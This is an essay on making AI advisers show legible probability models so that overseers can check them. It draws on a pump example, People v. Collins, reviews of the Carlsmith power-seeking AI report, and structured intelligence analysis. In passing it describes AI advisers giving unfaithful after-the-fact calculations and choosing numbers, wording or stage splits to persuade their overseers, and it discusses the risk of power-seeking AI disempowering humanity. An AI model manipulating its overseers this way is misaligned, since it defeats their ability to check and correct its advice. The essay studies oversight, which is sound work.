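# Legible quantitative arguments as a tool for overseeing AI recommendations

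## Asking an AI adviser for its probability model

A probability model is a written calculation of how likely something is. It lists the relevant factors, how they depend on each other, a number for each, and the resulting probability. Engineers have long built such models to estimate how often parts of a nuclear plant will fail, and some AI forecasting systems now write their predictions in the same form. One proposal for overseeing AI would require an AI adviser, meaning an AI system that recommends a course of action, to show the probability model behind each recommendation. The adviser would show it to its overseer, the person or institution that must accept, reject or correct the recommendation.

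US medical regulation contains a looser version of this requirement. Under the FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), software that advises clinicians is exempt from regulation as a device only if it meets four criteria, one of which is that clinicians can "independently review the basis" for its recommendations. The agency asks developers to describe the logic, data and validation results in plain language and to flag gaps such as missing patient data, but it does not ask for a probability model. Software for urgent decisions does not qualify for the exemption, because the clinician is unlikely to have time for the review. The same condition applies to any such scheme, since a calculation is legible only if the intended overseer can follow and check each step in the time available.

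Supporters expect overseers to examine the calculation behind a recommendation. An overseer who sees only the conclusion can just accept or reject it, but one who sees the calculation can ask where a particular number came from, or why two factors appear separately when they are really one. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, argues along these lines for fixing the structure of the calculation before the AI system answers, so that people can audit and contest the reasoning. Sceptics expect the calculation to impress overseers instead. Decimals and multiplication signs make advice look careful, and may lead overseers to accept weak advice they would have rejected in a plain sentence.

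*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) partly supports the sceptics. Participants valued the explanations that came with an AI tool's advice, and eye tracking showed that they looked longer at the explanation and less at the shift plan. Yet the explanations did not significantly change how much advice they accepted or how confident they felt. The paper describes the explanation as a "reassurance cue", meaning that participants did not use it to evaluate the advice.

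### A pump that may fail

Suppose an AI adviser monitors a pump and recommends a shutdown if the chance of failure in the next month exceeds 60 percent. Today it recommends a shutdown. Its probability model starts with a prior, which is the probability of failure before anyone looks at this particular pump. The prior is 20 percent, the share of pumps of this type and age that fail in a given month. The model then takes into account two pieces of evidence, a vibration warning and a report of bearing wear.

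The sum is easiest in odds, which are p/(1−p). A probability of 0.2 is odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Each piece of evidence has a likelihood ratio, the factor by which it multiplies the odds. To get it, divide the probability of seeing the evidence if the pump is about to fail by the probability of seeing it if the pump is sound. If 60 percent of failing pumps set off a vibration warning and 20 percent of sound ones do, the ratio is 3. If wear reports turn up for 40 percent of failing pumps and 10 percent of sound ones, the ratio is 4. Bayes' rule in its odds form is then a single multiplication:

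odds after the evidence = 0.25 × 3 × 4 = 3

A probability equals its odds divided by one plus the odds. Odds of 3 give a probability of 3/4, or 0.75, so the pump should stop.

The overseer then asks where the evidence came from and learns that the software writes its wear report from the readings of the same sensor that set off the warning. The warning therefore adds nothing to the report, so only the report's likelihood ratio of 4 counts. The odds are 0.25 × 4 = 1, so the probability is 0.5, which is too low to support the recommendation.

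The arithmetic was correct, but multiplying the two ratios is valid only if the pieces of evidence are conditionally independent. Among pumps about to fail, warnings must be equally common with and without a wear report, and the same must hold among sound pumps. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), which makes this assumption in a much larger probability model, illustrates the danger of counting the same evidence twice with Wittgenstein's example of a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys a second copy of the same newspaper to check it. Two different newspapers that rely on one wire report would be stronger evidence than two copies of the same newspaper, but weaker than two independent stories.

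The pump may be such an in-between case, where the warning still carries some information of its own. The 60 percent threshold corresponds to odds of 1.5, so given the wear report, the warning would need a remaining ratio above 1.5 for the recommendation to stand. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated how correlation between reports reduces their combined weight. In their constructed cases, a source issues three reports, each correct 65 percent of the time. If the reports err independently, three that agree count as three. At a correlation of 0.3 they count as 1.7 independent reports, at 0.6 as 1.3, and at 1 as a single report, because they are copies.

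The same paper tested whether telling AI systems to count each source once would fix double counting. Where the reports were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 cases, and their answers moved further from the correct probability. A blanket rule against double counting therefore assumes that reports from the same source are not independent, and somebody has to check that assumption.

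### Which errors show on the page

The double-counted sensor is a structural error, a wrong assumption about how factors relate. Three other kinds of error can affect the same estimate. A calculation error is wrong arithmetic. For example, adding the two ratios instead of multiplying them gives odds of 1.75 and a probability of 0.64, though the advice happens to stay the same. An input error is a wrong number. If 10 percent of such pumps fail in a month, not 20, the same evidence gives a probability of only 0.57. An omission error leaves out a relevant factor. For example, the model might leave out that a mechanic inspected the pump yesterday and found nothing. If that result is four times as likely for a sound pump as for a failing one, including its ratio of 1/4 lowers the odds from 3 to 0.75 and the probability to 0.43.

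The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance NUREG-1855 (2017) makes a similar distinction between parameter, model and completeness uncertainty, which correspond closely to input, structural and omission errors. For items missing from a plant's risk assessment, it describes a bounding analysis, which puts a conservative limit on how much the missing item could matter, but analysts can only do this for gaps they know about.

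*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) points out that a calculated probability assumes that the argument behind it is sound. The pump's 0.75 chance of failure therefore assumes that the adviser's probability model is sound. Suppose the overseer would return to the prior of 0.2 if it were not. With 80 percent confidence in the model, the chance of failure is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.64, and the shutdown stands. With 70 percent confidence, it is 0.585, and the pump keeps running. The decision changes at about 73 percent confidence.

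A reader can catch a calculation error from the page alone, and so can ordinary software. *Auditing AI Investment Recommendations as Executable Actions* (2026) found that leading AI systems failed mainly in computation rather than judgment, and that a layer of deterministic code eliminated those errors. The audit covered whether a recommended action was admissible, which is a narrower question than whether it was wise.

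People often miss errors that are in plain view. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) reports nine experiments in which more than 1,000 participants inspected spreadsheets and found, on average, 60 percent of the errors. In one study, experienced developers inspected a spreadsheet with 14 errors. Fewer than 40 percent of them caught any given one of the seven hardest, and nobody found all 14. A pump calculation with three numbers is much easier to read than a spreadsheet, but a realistic probability model may not be.

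Finding errors in the inputs takes outside knowledge, in this case the maintenance records. The page still helps by showing how large the errors would have to be to change the recommendation. The odds came out at 3 against a threshold of 1.5, so the recommendation holds as long as the inputs together overstate the odds by less than a factor of two. An overseer who thinks the wear report might deserve a 3 instead of a 4 can let it go, as can one who suspects the prior is half what it should be, since correcting it would raise the odds. An overseer who suspects the prior is double what it should be should call to check, because correcting it would bring the odds down to the threshold.

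When a probability model contains a structural error, anyone can see the assumption, because two ratios have been multiplied, but only someone who knows the wiring can tell that it is false. If the model names the sensor behind each ratio, readers can see the double count, but the AI adviser controls whether the names are included. Omissions are harder to catch because nothing on the page indicates that an inspection is missing, and Panko notes that detection rates for omission errors tend to be very low. Someone else has to supply the missing factor, such as the mechanic, a second analyst, or an opposing AI in a debate.

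The last problem is detachment, which occurs when the probability model on display did not produce the recommendation. Suppose the AI adviser recommends a shutdown at every vibration warning because operators in its training data did so, and then picks a prior and two ratios that come out above 60 percent. Every number could be defensible, so reading the model more closely will not reveal the problem. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) cites research showing that AI systems' accounts of their own reasoning may not reflect how they reached the answer, and can leave out factors that biased it. Such accounts are called unfaithful. Running the AI adviser again with a changed input might expose detachment. If it still recommends a shutdown when the vibration reading is normal, the calculation probably did not produce the recommendation.

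### Seeing the working and verifying the answer

Detachment matters less for a single decision than one might think, according to *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023). The paper argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer, and that a faithful account of the AI's reasoning often fails to do that.

Fok and Weld give the example of an AI that says a maze has a path to the exit. A person who can't see the path must either trust the answer or solve the maze. If the AI draws the path, the person can quickly trace it, and how the AI found it doesn't matter. In a different example, an AI judges a film review to be positive and highlights the phrases that led to that judgment, such as praise for the special effects. The highlights may accurately show what drove the judgment, but the review ends in disappointment, so the answer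 is wrong. Fok and Weld call this case "plausible but wrong".

Fok and Weld review 29 decision tasks from earlier experiments. In the five tasks where the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, person and AI together outperformed either alone. In 21 of the other 24, they did not. In the remaining three, the AI's answer and a confidence score produced the same kind of gain without the explanation. The split is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results had been published.

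An overseer can check the arithmetic in the pump calculation, like the path through the maze, but not the inputs. Anyone can retrace 0.25 × 3 × 4. The 3 and the 4 are like the highlighted phrases in the film review, because they may look reasonable but inspecting them can't confirm them. Detachment matters again for this reason. If the overseer could verify every input and assumption, a calculation made up after the fact would serve as well as an honest one. When the overseer can't, an AI adviser that wants a particular answer can choose numbers that produce it.

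Finding a flaw in an argument does not prove that its conclusion is false. Correcting for the double-counted sensor still leaves a 0.5 probability that the pump is faulty, and someone still has to decide what to do.

Zhang and colleagues set a stricter standard for checking, under which a passed check is evidence only if a false claim had a known chance of failing it. In their example, an AI system claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organizer writes out the full list of requirements, draws one at random and compares it with the records. With 100 requirements, a schedule with a conflict has at least a 1 in 100 chance of failing on each draw. If the organizer carries out each check correctly 90 percent of the time, it takes more than 300 passes to hold the risk of accepting a bad schedule to 5 percent. A probability model is even harder to check this way because nobody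 has a full list of the factors it should include, and drawing at random from the factors it does include can't reveal a missing one.

### What a fair test has to measure

Overreliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. A test of probability models has to record both, but many convenient measures record neither. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies of how people rely on AI advice. They note that trust ratings can be high for a system that merely agrees with the user. The share of advice accepted doesn't distinguish good advice from bad. Even the accuracy of the final decisions, which 16 of the studies used, can mislead.

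In an invented example, the AI adviser is right about 80 pumps in 100. Overseers given bare recommendations accept 70 percent of the right ones and 40 percent of the wrong ones, so they make the right decision for 56 + 12 = 68 pumps. Overseers given probability models accept 90 percent of the right ones and 80 percent of the wrong ones, so they make the right decision for 72 + 4 = 76. Accuracy rises, but overreliance doubles. If the AI adviser then deteriorates until it is right only half the time, overseers make the right decision for 65 pumps with bare recommendations and 55 with probability models. Because an overseer's job is to notice when the AI adviser is not good, a gain that depends on it being good is of little use.

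In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to advice raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16 percent. The gain came from cases where the advice was correct. People followed correct advice 74.6 percent of the time with explanations and 69.9 percent without. They successfully overrode wrong advice 37.7 percent of the time with explanations and 40.0 percent without, a difference well within chance. The paper warns against interpreting the overall gain as a better ability to tell good advice from bad.

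A test of the probability model should include three comparison groups. One should see only the recommendation. Another should see the recommendation with a prose explanation, since any benefit of the model might come from having reasons of some sort. A third should see the recommendation with the model's final figure, such as "75 percent", but no working. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people who read an AI's prose explanation agreed with 84.2 percent of its correct predictions but recovered from only 16.2 percent of its wrong ones. People who saw a predicted probability instead agreed with 75.8 percent of the correct predictions and recovered from 37.5 percent of the wrong ones. These are raw differences without a statistical test, but they leave open the possibility that a single number provides most of the benefit and the calculation behind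 it adds little.

A single outcome does not show whether advice was sound. A pump with a true 0.75 probability of failing within a month will keep running through that month one time in four, and the advice to stop it was still sound. Fok and Weld raise the same objection to grading reliance by outcomes, since two identical loan applicants can get the same forecast and one repays while the other defaults. An experimenter can avoid the problem by constructing cases with known correct probabilities, as Shao and colleagues did, and planting errors in some of the calculations. Planting different kinds of errors would also show whether overseers catch more than arithmetic mistakes.

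Most of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed asked people to decide before showing them the advice, which distinguishes people who changed their minds because of the advice from those who already agreed with it. But 20 of the 22 used lay people or crowd workers. This is a serious limitation for the pump example, because the plant's own engineer might immediately notice that the warning and the wear report share a sensor, while a crowd worker has no way of knowing that.

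## Two human probability arguments under review: People v. Collins and the Carlsmith report

The pump is an invented example, but the next two are real. In 1964 a prosecutor in Los Angeles multiplied six probabilities to persuade a jury that a couple had committed a robbery. In 2021 a researcher multiplied six probabilities to estimate the risk that AI systems will permanently disempower humanity. Other people later reviewed both calculations factor by factor. The two cases test whether reviewers can find the faults in a written-out calculation, though they don't test an AI adviser, because humans wrote both. The robbery trial also gives some idea of what can happen when the audience can't find the faults.

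### A robbery in San Pedro

On June 18, 1964, someone pushed Juanita Brooks to the ground in an alley in San Pedro and took her purse. She looked up and saw a young woman with blondish hair running away. A neighbour, John Bass, saw a woman with a dark blonde ponytail run out of the alley and get into a yellow car driven by a Black man with a beard and mustache. Police arrested Janet and Malcolm Collins, who roughly fitted the description.

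In the Supreme Court of California's *People v. Collins* (1968), the identification evidence was shaky. Brooks could not identify Janet and had never seen Malcolm. Bass identified Malcolm at the trial but admitted being unsure at an earlier police lineup. Other evidence included the $35 in traffic fines Malcolm paid the day after the robbery and the couple's differing accounts of where the money came from.

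To strengthen the identification, the prosecutor called a mathematics instructor from a state college. The instructor explained the product rule, which says that the probability of several independent events all occurring is the product of their separate probabilities. The prosecutor then supplied the probabilities himself:

| Characteristic | Proposed probability |
|---|---|
| Partly yellow car | 1/10 |
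| Man with a mustache | 1/4 |
| Woman with a ponytail | 1/10 |
| Woman with blond hair | 1/3 |
| Black man with a beard | 1/10 |
| Interracial couple in a car | 1/1,000 |

The product is 1 in 12 million. The prosecutor called the figures "conservative estimates", told the jury the real chance was more like 1 in a billion, and invited jurors to substitute their own numbers. The jury convicted both defendants after about eight hours of deliberation and five ballots. Malcolm appealed, and in March 1968 the court reversed his conviction, with one judge dissenting.

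### What the court found in the table

The court first found that no evidence supported the input probabilities. The prosecutor had asked the instructor for the probability that a car would be yellow, and the instructor said he couldn't give one. The court doubted that anyone could collect such figures, because nobody could work out afterwards which cars and people might have been at the scene.

No one had shown that the factors were independent, either. Most men with beards also have mustaches, so multiplying 1/10 for the beard by 1/4 for the mustache largely counts the same fact twice, as with the pump's warning and wear report. If every bearded man had a mustache, the 1/4 would be left out and the product would be 1 in 3 million. Time's *Trial by Mathematics*, a news report on the ruling, noted another overlap, between the bearded man and the interracial couple.

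The table also had no row for the chance that witnesses were mistaken. The court suggested that the woman might have been a light-skinned Black woman with bleached hair, or that the driver might have worn a false beard. Whether Malcolm had a beard at the time was also disputed. Defence witnesses supported his claim that he had shaved it off on June 2, but according to other testimony he had a beard in court on June 19.

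The last objection would hold even if the table had been perfect. At best, 1 in 12 million was the chance that a random couple would match the description. The prosecutor treated it as the chance that the Collinses were innocent, a mistake now known as the prosecutor's fallacy. If enough couples could have been in the area, more than one may well fit even a rare description.

The court worked this out in an appendix. Suppose that 12 million couples could have been at the scene and that each has a 1 in 12 million chance of matching. The expected number of matching couples is then 1, and the calculation runs as follows:

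- The chance that no couple matches is (1 − 1/12,000,000)^12,000,000, or about 0.368.
- The chance that exactly one matches is also about 0.368.
- The chance that at least one matches is 1 − 0.368 = 0.632.
- The chance that more than one matches is 0.632 − 0.368 = 0.264.

The witnesses had seen one such couple, so at least one existed. Given that, the chance of another is 0.264/0.632, or about 42 percent. (The court wrote "approximately 41 percent"; the exact limit is (e − 2)/(e − 1), or 0.418.)

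This calculation has an unsupported input of its own. The court conceded that nobody could determine the number of couples, but put it at more than "several million" and said that the chance of a second match soon exceeds 40 percent. That chance is 4 percent with 1 million couples and 12 percent with 3 million, and it passes 40 percent only above about 11 million. Because the court had also written out its working, the statisticians Fairley and Mosteller were later able to examine its model alongside the prosecutor's numbers.

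The odds form from the pump example comes closer to answering the jury's question. Suppose again that there are 12 million couples, one of them guilty, and that before hearing the description a juror considers each equally likely to be guilty. The prior odds against the Collinses are about 12 million to 1. If the witnesses were right, the guilty couple is certain to match, while an innocent couple has a 1 in 12 million chance, so the likelihood ratio is 12 million. Combining the two gives even odds, or a 50 percent probability of guilt. With 1 million couples it would be 92 percent. The other evidence, including the fines and the alibi, would then raise or lower the figure. Even with the prosecutor's numbers, the description was useful evidence but fell far short of proof.

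The jury also had the table, but the court thought that few jurors or defence lawyers could be expected to see the basic flaw. The court had unusual help from Laurence Tribe, a law clerk who had majored in mathematics and who drafted much of the opinion, a fact he disclosed only in 2004. Because the table listed the beard and the mustache separately, Tribe could point out that the two traits overlap. He could not have done this if the instructor had just told the jury that another such couple was extremely unlikely. But the calculation was legible only to the reviewers on appeal, and their ruling came more than three years after the verdict.

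### Do numbers overawe jurors?

The court believed that the mathematics had unduly impressed the jurors, and that Malcolm would probably have had a better result without it. One trial can't establish this, because the jury also heard plenty of other evidence and no other jury heard the same case without the table.

Tribe, by then a Harvard law professor, made the general argument in *Trial by Mathematics* (1971). He concluded that the usefulness of mathematical methods at trial "has been greatly exaggerated", and that they would conflict with other important values even if they made verdicts more accurate. His best-known worry was about persuasion. In a newspaper summary reproduced in LLRX's *Calculating Justice* (2013), the "overbearing impressiveness" of numbers tends to "dwarf" other evidence. A juror can weigh 1 in 12 million at a glance but has no obvious figure for a witness's hesitation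 at a lineup.

*Human Information Processing and Adjudication* (1980) called Tribe's article perhaps the most thorough critique of mathematical proof, and examined it using research on how people judge probabilities. Jurors who aren't given a calculation still have to judge how likely guilt is, and the rules of thumb they use also produce errors, so the fair comparison is between jurors with numbers and jurors without them.

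Experiments with mock jurors have mostly found that they underweight statistical evidence, the opposite of what Tribe feared. In *Bayes' Theorem in the Trial Process* (1988), Faigman and Baglioni asked people to estimate the probability of guilt before and after they heard blood-type evidence. People raised their estimates by less than Bayes' rule required, and an expert's explanation of the rule did little to help. For example, if a juror starts at 25 percent and learns that the defendant's blood matches a type shared by 5 percent of innocent people, the likelihood ratio is 20. The juror should then move to 87 percent, and stopping at 60 percent would treat the match as much weaker evidence than it is.

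In *Interpretation of Statistical Evidence in Criminal Trials* (1987), Thompson and Schumann found that people made opposite errors in interpreting a match, and that the wording affected their errors. Their participants read about a defendant whose hair matched hair from the crime scene. Some committed the prosecutor's fallacy, more often when they read only the chance of a match than when they also read how many people in the city would match. Many also accepted the reverse argument, that a match means nothing because thousands of other people would match too.

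These results are evidence against the idea that any number will overwhelm a jury. They are weaker evidence about a case like Collins, because a jury could give too little weight to a sound statistic and still accept an unsound one. The wording effect is also a problem for anyone who relies on an AI adviser to present its own figures, since the adviser could choose the wording that persuades.

Courts continued to accept probabilities calculated by multiplication. Decades later, in *People v. Wilson*, the Supreme Court of California, which had also decided *Collins*, upheld the use of DNA evidence with an estimate that one Caucasian in 96 billion would match the blood at the scene. DNA analysts also multiply frequencies to reach such figures, but they take the frequencies from population data, whereas the prosecutor in *Collins* made them up.

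### Six premises and a 5 percent risk

The second calculation went to readers much better equipped to examine it. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set out an argument that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, by 2070. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as research or military strategy, and that make plans with an understanding of what power would let them do. The argument has six premises, each with a probability:

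1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems (65 percent).
2. There are strong incentives to build them (80 percent).
3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy (40 percent).
4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage (65 percent).
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered (40 percent).
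6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe (95 percent).

The probabilities in the Carlsmith report multiply to about 5 percent. Unlike the prosecutor's calculation in People v. Collins, this one doesn't require the premises to be independent, because each number is the probability of a premise given that all the earlier ones are true. Multiplying conditional probabilities in this way is always valid, but the probabilities are hard to judge.

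Carlsmith was far more cautious with his result than the prosecutor had been. Low and high inputs gave results of roughly 1 and 40 percent, and he said his own central estimate varied between 1 and 10 percent "depending on my mood". He offered the numbers mainly to make disagreement more productive. By May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent.

Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that employed him, asked for reviews, and twelve reviewers made theirs public. Later it paid the forecasting company Good Judgment to put the same premises to superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction. Carlsmith (2023), in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, published their answers. Ten of the twelve earlier reviewers gave figures that fit the six-premise form closely enough to compare, although one skipped the last premise:

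| Premise | Original report | Ten reviewers, lowest to highest | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasible by 2070 | 65% | 10–90% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 20–90% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment is harder | 40% | 0.1–80% | 58% |
| 4. Trillion-dollar damage | 65% | 10–95% | 25% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 0.5–95% | 5% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 50–98% | 40% |
| Overall | 5% | 0.00002–65% | 1% |

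Nate Soares, one of the two reviewers outside the table, put the overall risk above 77 percent, nearly four million times the lowest estimate.

The exercise can still be useful despite this spread, because the estimates for each premise show where the reviewers disagree. The philosopher David Thorstad had the lowest total, and two of his estimates account for nearly all of the gap with the original report: 0.1 percent for the third premise and 0.5 percent for the fifth. Anyone who disputes his total can start with those two. Judging only by their totals, two other reviewers appear to agree, since both arrived at about 2 percent. But the philosopher David Wallace gave the first premise 10 percent and the fourth 95 percent, while an anonymous software engineer gave the first 90 percent and the fourth 10 percent.

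The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises, and the product of their probabilities for those premises is twice his. For the last three, their product is about one-fiftieth of his. Carlsmith considered one of these, the sixth premise, to be largely a question of ethics, so forecasting skill may not help much with it.

Finding the disagreement did not settle it, as Carlsmith moved only somewhat towards the superforecasters' view after reading their arguments. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result on a larger scale. Specialists and superforecasters spent four months in a tournament with incentives to share their best arguments, and neither side materially changed the other's mind. One participant later commented that barely any arguing had taken place, at least in their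 own group, so the tournament may be weaker evidence about the power of arguments than it seems. In Collins the reviewers could show that the prosecutor had made mistakes. But most of the numbers in the table above are judgments about events that haven't happened, and a reviewer can reject one without being able to show that it is wrong.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Some critics objected to the form of the argument as well as to its numbers. In 2016 the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky described the "multiple-stage fallacy", in which someone lists many stages on the way to an outcome, gives each a moderate probability, and multiplies them, so that the outcome looks very unlikely. His example was an August 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver had listed six stages and given each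 50 percent, which multiplies to 1 in 64. After Trump got through the first four, his chance was 25 percent by Silver's numbers, but prediction markets had it at 74 percent.

According to Yudkowsky, people make three errors. They don't update enough when they imagine that the earlier stages have already happened, they overlook other routes to the same outcome, and they avoid extreme probabilities, so every added stage lowers the product.

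An invented example illustrates the first error. Suppose a disaster happens only if six safeguards all fail. They are equally likely to be all well maintained, in which case each fails 20 percent of the time, or all neglected, in which case each fails 90 percent of the time. Each safeguard therefore has a 55 percent chance of failing overall, and multiplying 0.55 by itself six times puts the chance of disaster under 3 percent. But if the first safeguard fails, neglect becomes the likelier explanation, and the chance that the second fails rises to 77 percent. If the first five fail, the chance that the sixth does too is about 90 percent. The true probability of disaster is 27 percent, nearly ten times the multiplied figure.

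Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, applied the objection to the report. He argued that someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of n stages will end up with a probability near 1 in 2^n, whatever the subject. Six stages give about 1.5 percent and three give 12.5 percent, and the report's 5 percent falls between them. Soares's own estimate fell from 77 percent with a three-premise version of the argument to 69 percent with all six premises, although he knew about the bias and was looking for it.

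In two other sets of estimates, the premises also multiply to less than the overall figure. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most pessimistic of the ten reviewers in the table, gave premises that multiply to 44 percent but an overall figure of 65 percent. The superforecasters' premises multiply to 0.2 percent, a fifth of their direct estimate. Neither gap is clear evidence of the bias, because Kokotajlo may have included catastrophes that the six premises don't cover, and the superforecasters' figures are medians, which needn't multiply to the median of everyone's totals.

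Carlsmith had anticipated part of this. An appendix to the report condenses the argument into three premises, with probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent, which again multiply to about 5 percent. He gave this agreement little weight because he was by then used to thinking in terms of six premises. He also accepted that a catastrophe could happen even if some of the premises were false, and would have added a percentage point or two for that.

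Carlsmith's main reply, in an online discussion of the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, was that combining stages into one claim has dangers too, because it can hide how many things have to happen for the claim to be true. Replying to Soares, he gave the example of a forecast that someone will win the lottery and soon afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark eats them, which nobody should estimate in a single step. He added that if a common cause links the stages, a good argument makes that cause a premise. He partly conceded a point about one number. Soares had argued that few AI systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but not to disempower everyone, and Carlsmith said he had been considering a change to his fifth premise for that reason.

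Jeff Kaufman also objected to the label. Yudkowsky had cited Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics will work as an "egregious" case. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Kaufman agreed that people can misuse the method, but said that his own probabilities were already conditional and that he wanted to see how the method had performed elsewhere before anyone called it a fallacy. A former participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting competition, recalled that its top forecasters had used the method all the time.

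The bias can also run upwards. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* makes this point about arguments that list many alternative routes to an outcome. Six independent routes at 20 percent each make the outcome 74 percent likely. An AI adviser could therefore push an estimate down by dividing the route to an outcome into many stages, or up by listing many routes, without giving any single number that looked unreasonable.

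Soares suggested also writing the opposite conclusion as a chain of requirements, to check whether the two answers are compatible. In his example, humanity survives to 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and researchers approach it seriously and competently. Assigning these requirements probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 percent gives a 22.5 percent chance of survival, compared with about 95 percent in the original report. Carlsmith found the exercise helpful but disputed the word "only", because humanity might survive without one or more of the three.

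## Structured techniques in intelligence analysis

In the last two cases, reviewers examined arguments that somebody had chosen to write out. Intelligence agencies have tried to get analysts to write out their reasoning routinely. Two failures prompted this effort, one before the attacks of September 11, 2001 and the other before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when agencies relied partly on an informant code-named Curveball who had fabricated his claims about Iraqi biological weapons. In 2004 the US Congress required agencies to use "alternative analysis", an older name for structured analytic techniques. These are set procedures that make analysts consider several explanations and record how they chose between them.

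One of the best-known structured techniques is the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), which the CIA veteran Richards Heuer devised. In *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer called it a "surprisingly effective, proven process" and recommended it for controversial questions where analysts want to leave "an audit trail". According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006), Robert Folker of the US Air Force found in an early comparison in 2000 that ACH had a significant advantage over less formal approaches.

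Intelligence agencies adopted ACH tables for much the same reasons that people now give for making an AI adviser show its calculation, and researchers have since tested them in randomized trials. An ACH table holds marks instead of probabilities, so it isn't a probability model.

### Filling in the matrix

Suppose troops are gathering near a border, and an analyst must judge whether they are preparing for an exercise or an attack. ACH has eight steps:

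1. List the hypotheses, which should cover every possibility without overlapping.
2. List the relevant evidence.
3. Draw a matrix with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence. Go along each row and mark how consistent the evidence is with each hypothesis.
4. Remove evidence that doesn't help to tell the hypotheses apart.
5. Add up the inconsistent marks in each column and ignore the consistent ones. The hypothesis with the lowest total is the most likely.
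6. Check how far the result depends on a few critical items.
7. Report the conclusion.
8. List future events that would support or undermine it.

The fifth step is unusual because the analyst counts only the evidence that conflicts with each hypothesis. Heuer intended this to prevent confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a favoured explanation and neglect the rest.

The trouble is that some conflicts are much more serious than others. In this invented example, the analyst has three pieces of evidence:

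| Evidence | Probability before an exercise | Probability before an attack | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers' leave cancelled | 40% | 50% | Inconsistent with exercise |
| Extra fuel delivered | 60% | 75% | Inconsistent with exercise |
| No field hospitals | 80% | 4% | Inconsistent with attack |

The exercise has two conflicts and the attack has one, so ACH ranks the attack as more likely. But the conflicts with the exercise are weak. Cancelled leave is 0.8 times as likely before an exercise as before an attack, and so are the fuel deliveries. The missing hospitals are only 0.05 times as likely before an attack as before an exercise. If the three pieces of evidence are conditionally independent, the odds in favour of an exercise change by a factor of:

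0.8 × 0.8 / 0.05 = 12.8

An analyst who began by thinking the two equally likely should now put the exercise at 93 percent.

Some versions of ACH have a stronger mark for serious conflicts, such as −2 instead of −1. If the analyst gives the missing hospitals −2, the two hypotheses tie. Deleting the two weak items at step 4 would produce the right ranking, but ACH has no rule for how weak an item must be to be deleted. Two analysts who agree about every probability in the table could therefore reach opposite conclusions.

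### Fifty analysts and four tribes

In *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) tested the method (ACH) on 50 analysts at a British intelligence organization, who had 14 months' experience on average. A randomly chosen half received half a day of ACH training and had to use the method. The others worked however they liked and got the training afterwards.

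The analysts had to judge which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common each of 12 characteristics was in it, such as having a job or speaking a particular language. They also knew which characteristics the man had. Unlike most intelligence problems, this one has a calculable answer, if the characteristics are independent within each tribe:

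| Tribe | Share of population | Probability given the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Acanda | 5% | 8% |
| Bango | 20% | 15% |
| Conda | 30% | 46% |
| Dengo | 45% | 31% |

Nine of the 25 analysts using ACH chose Conda, as did 8 of the 24 others who gave an answer. Random guessing would have been right a quarter of the time, so neither group did well.

Dividing each tribe's final probability by its share of the population shows how strongly the characteristics alone favour that tribe. By that measure Acanda and Conda are about equal, and Conda's final probability is much higher only because its population is six times as large. ACH has no step for population shares, and three of the 25 analysts using it took them into account, compared with 13 of the 25 others. The task therefore put ACH at a disadvantage, and Dhami and colleagues acknowledge that the method will depart from Bayes' rule when the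 hypotheses start out so unequal. But real hypotheses, such as a troop exercise and an invasion, often start out unequal too.

The training did make analysts more thorough. Twenty-three of them used all 12 pieces of evidence, compared with 17 in the other group, and 15 checked how sensitive their conclusion was to their assumptions, compared with one. But most didn't follow the fifth step. Only five counted just the conflicting evidence, while 19 counted evidence on both sides, which Dhami and colleagues consider an improvement because it discards less evidence. Only one of the 25 applied the scoring rule consistently across the evidence.

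Nine of the 25 also reached a conclusion that didn't match their own matrix. This looks like a human case of detachment, in which the reasoning shown did not produce the answer. The researchers found no such mismatch among the analysts without ACH, but they could check only 16 of them.

### Repairing the numbers afterwards

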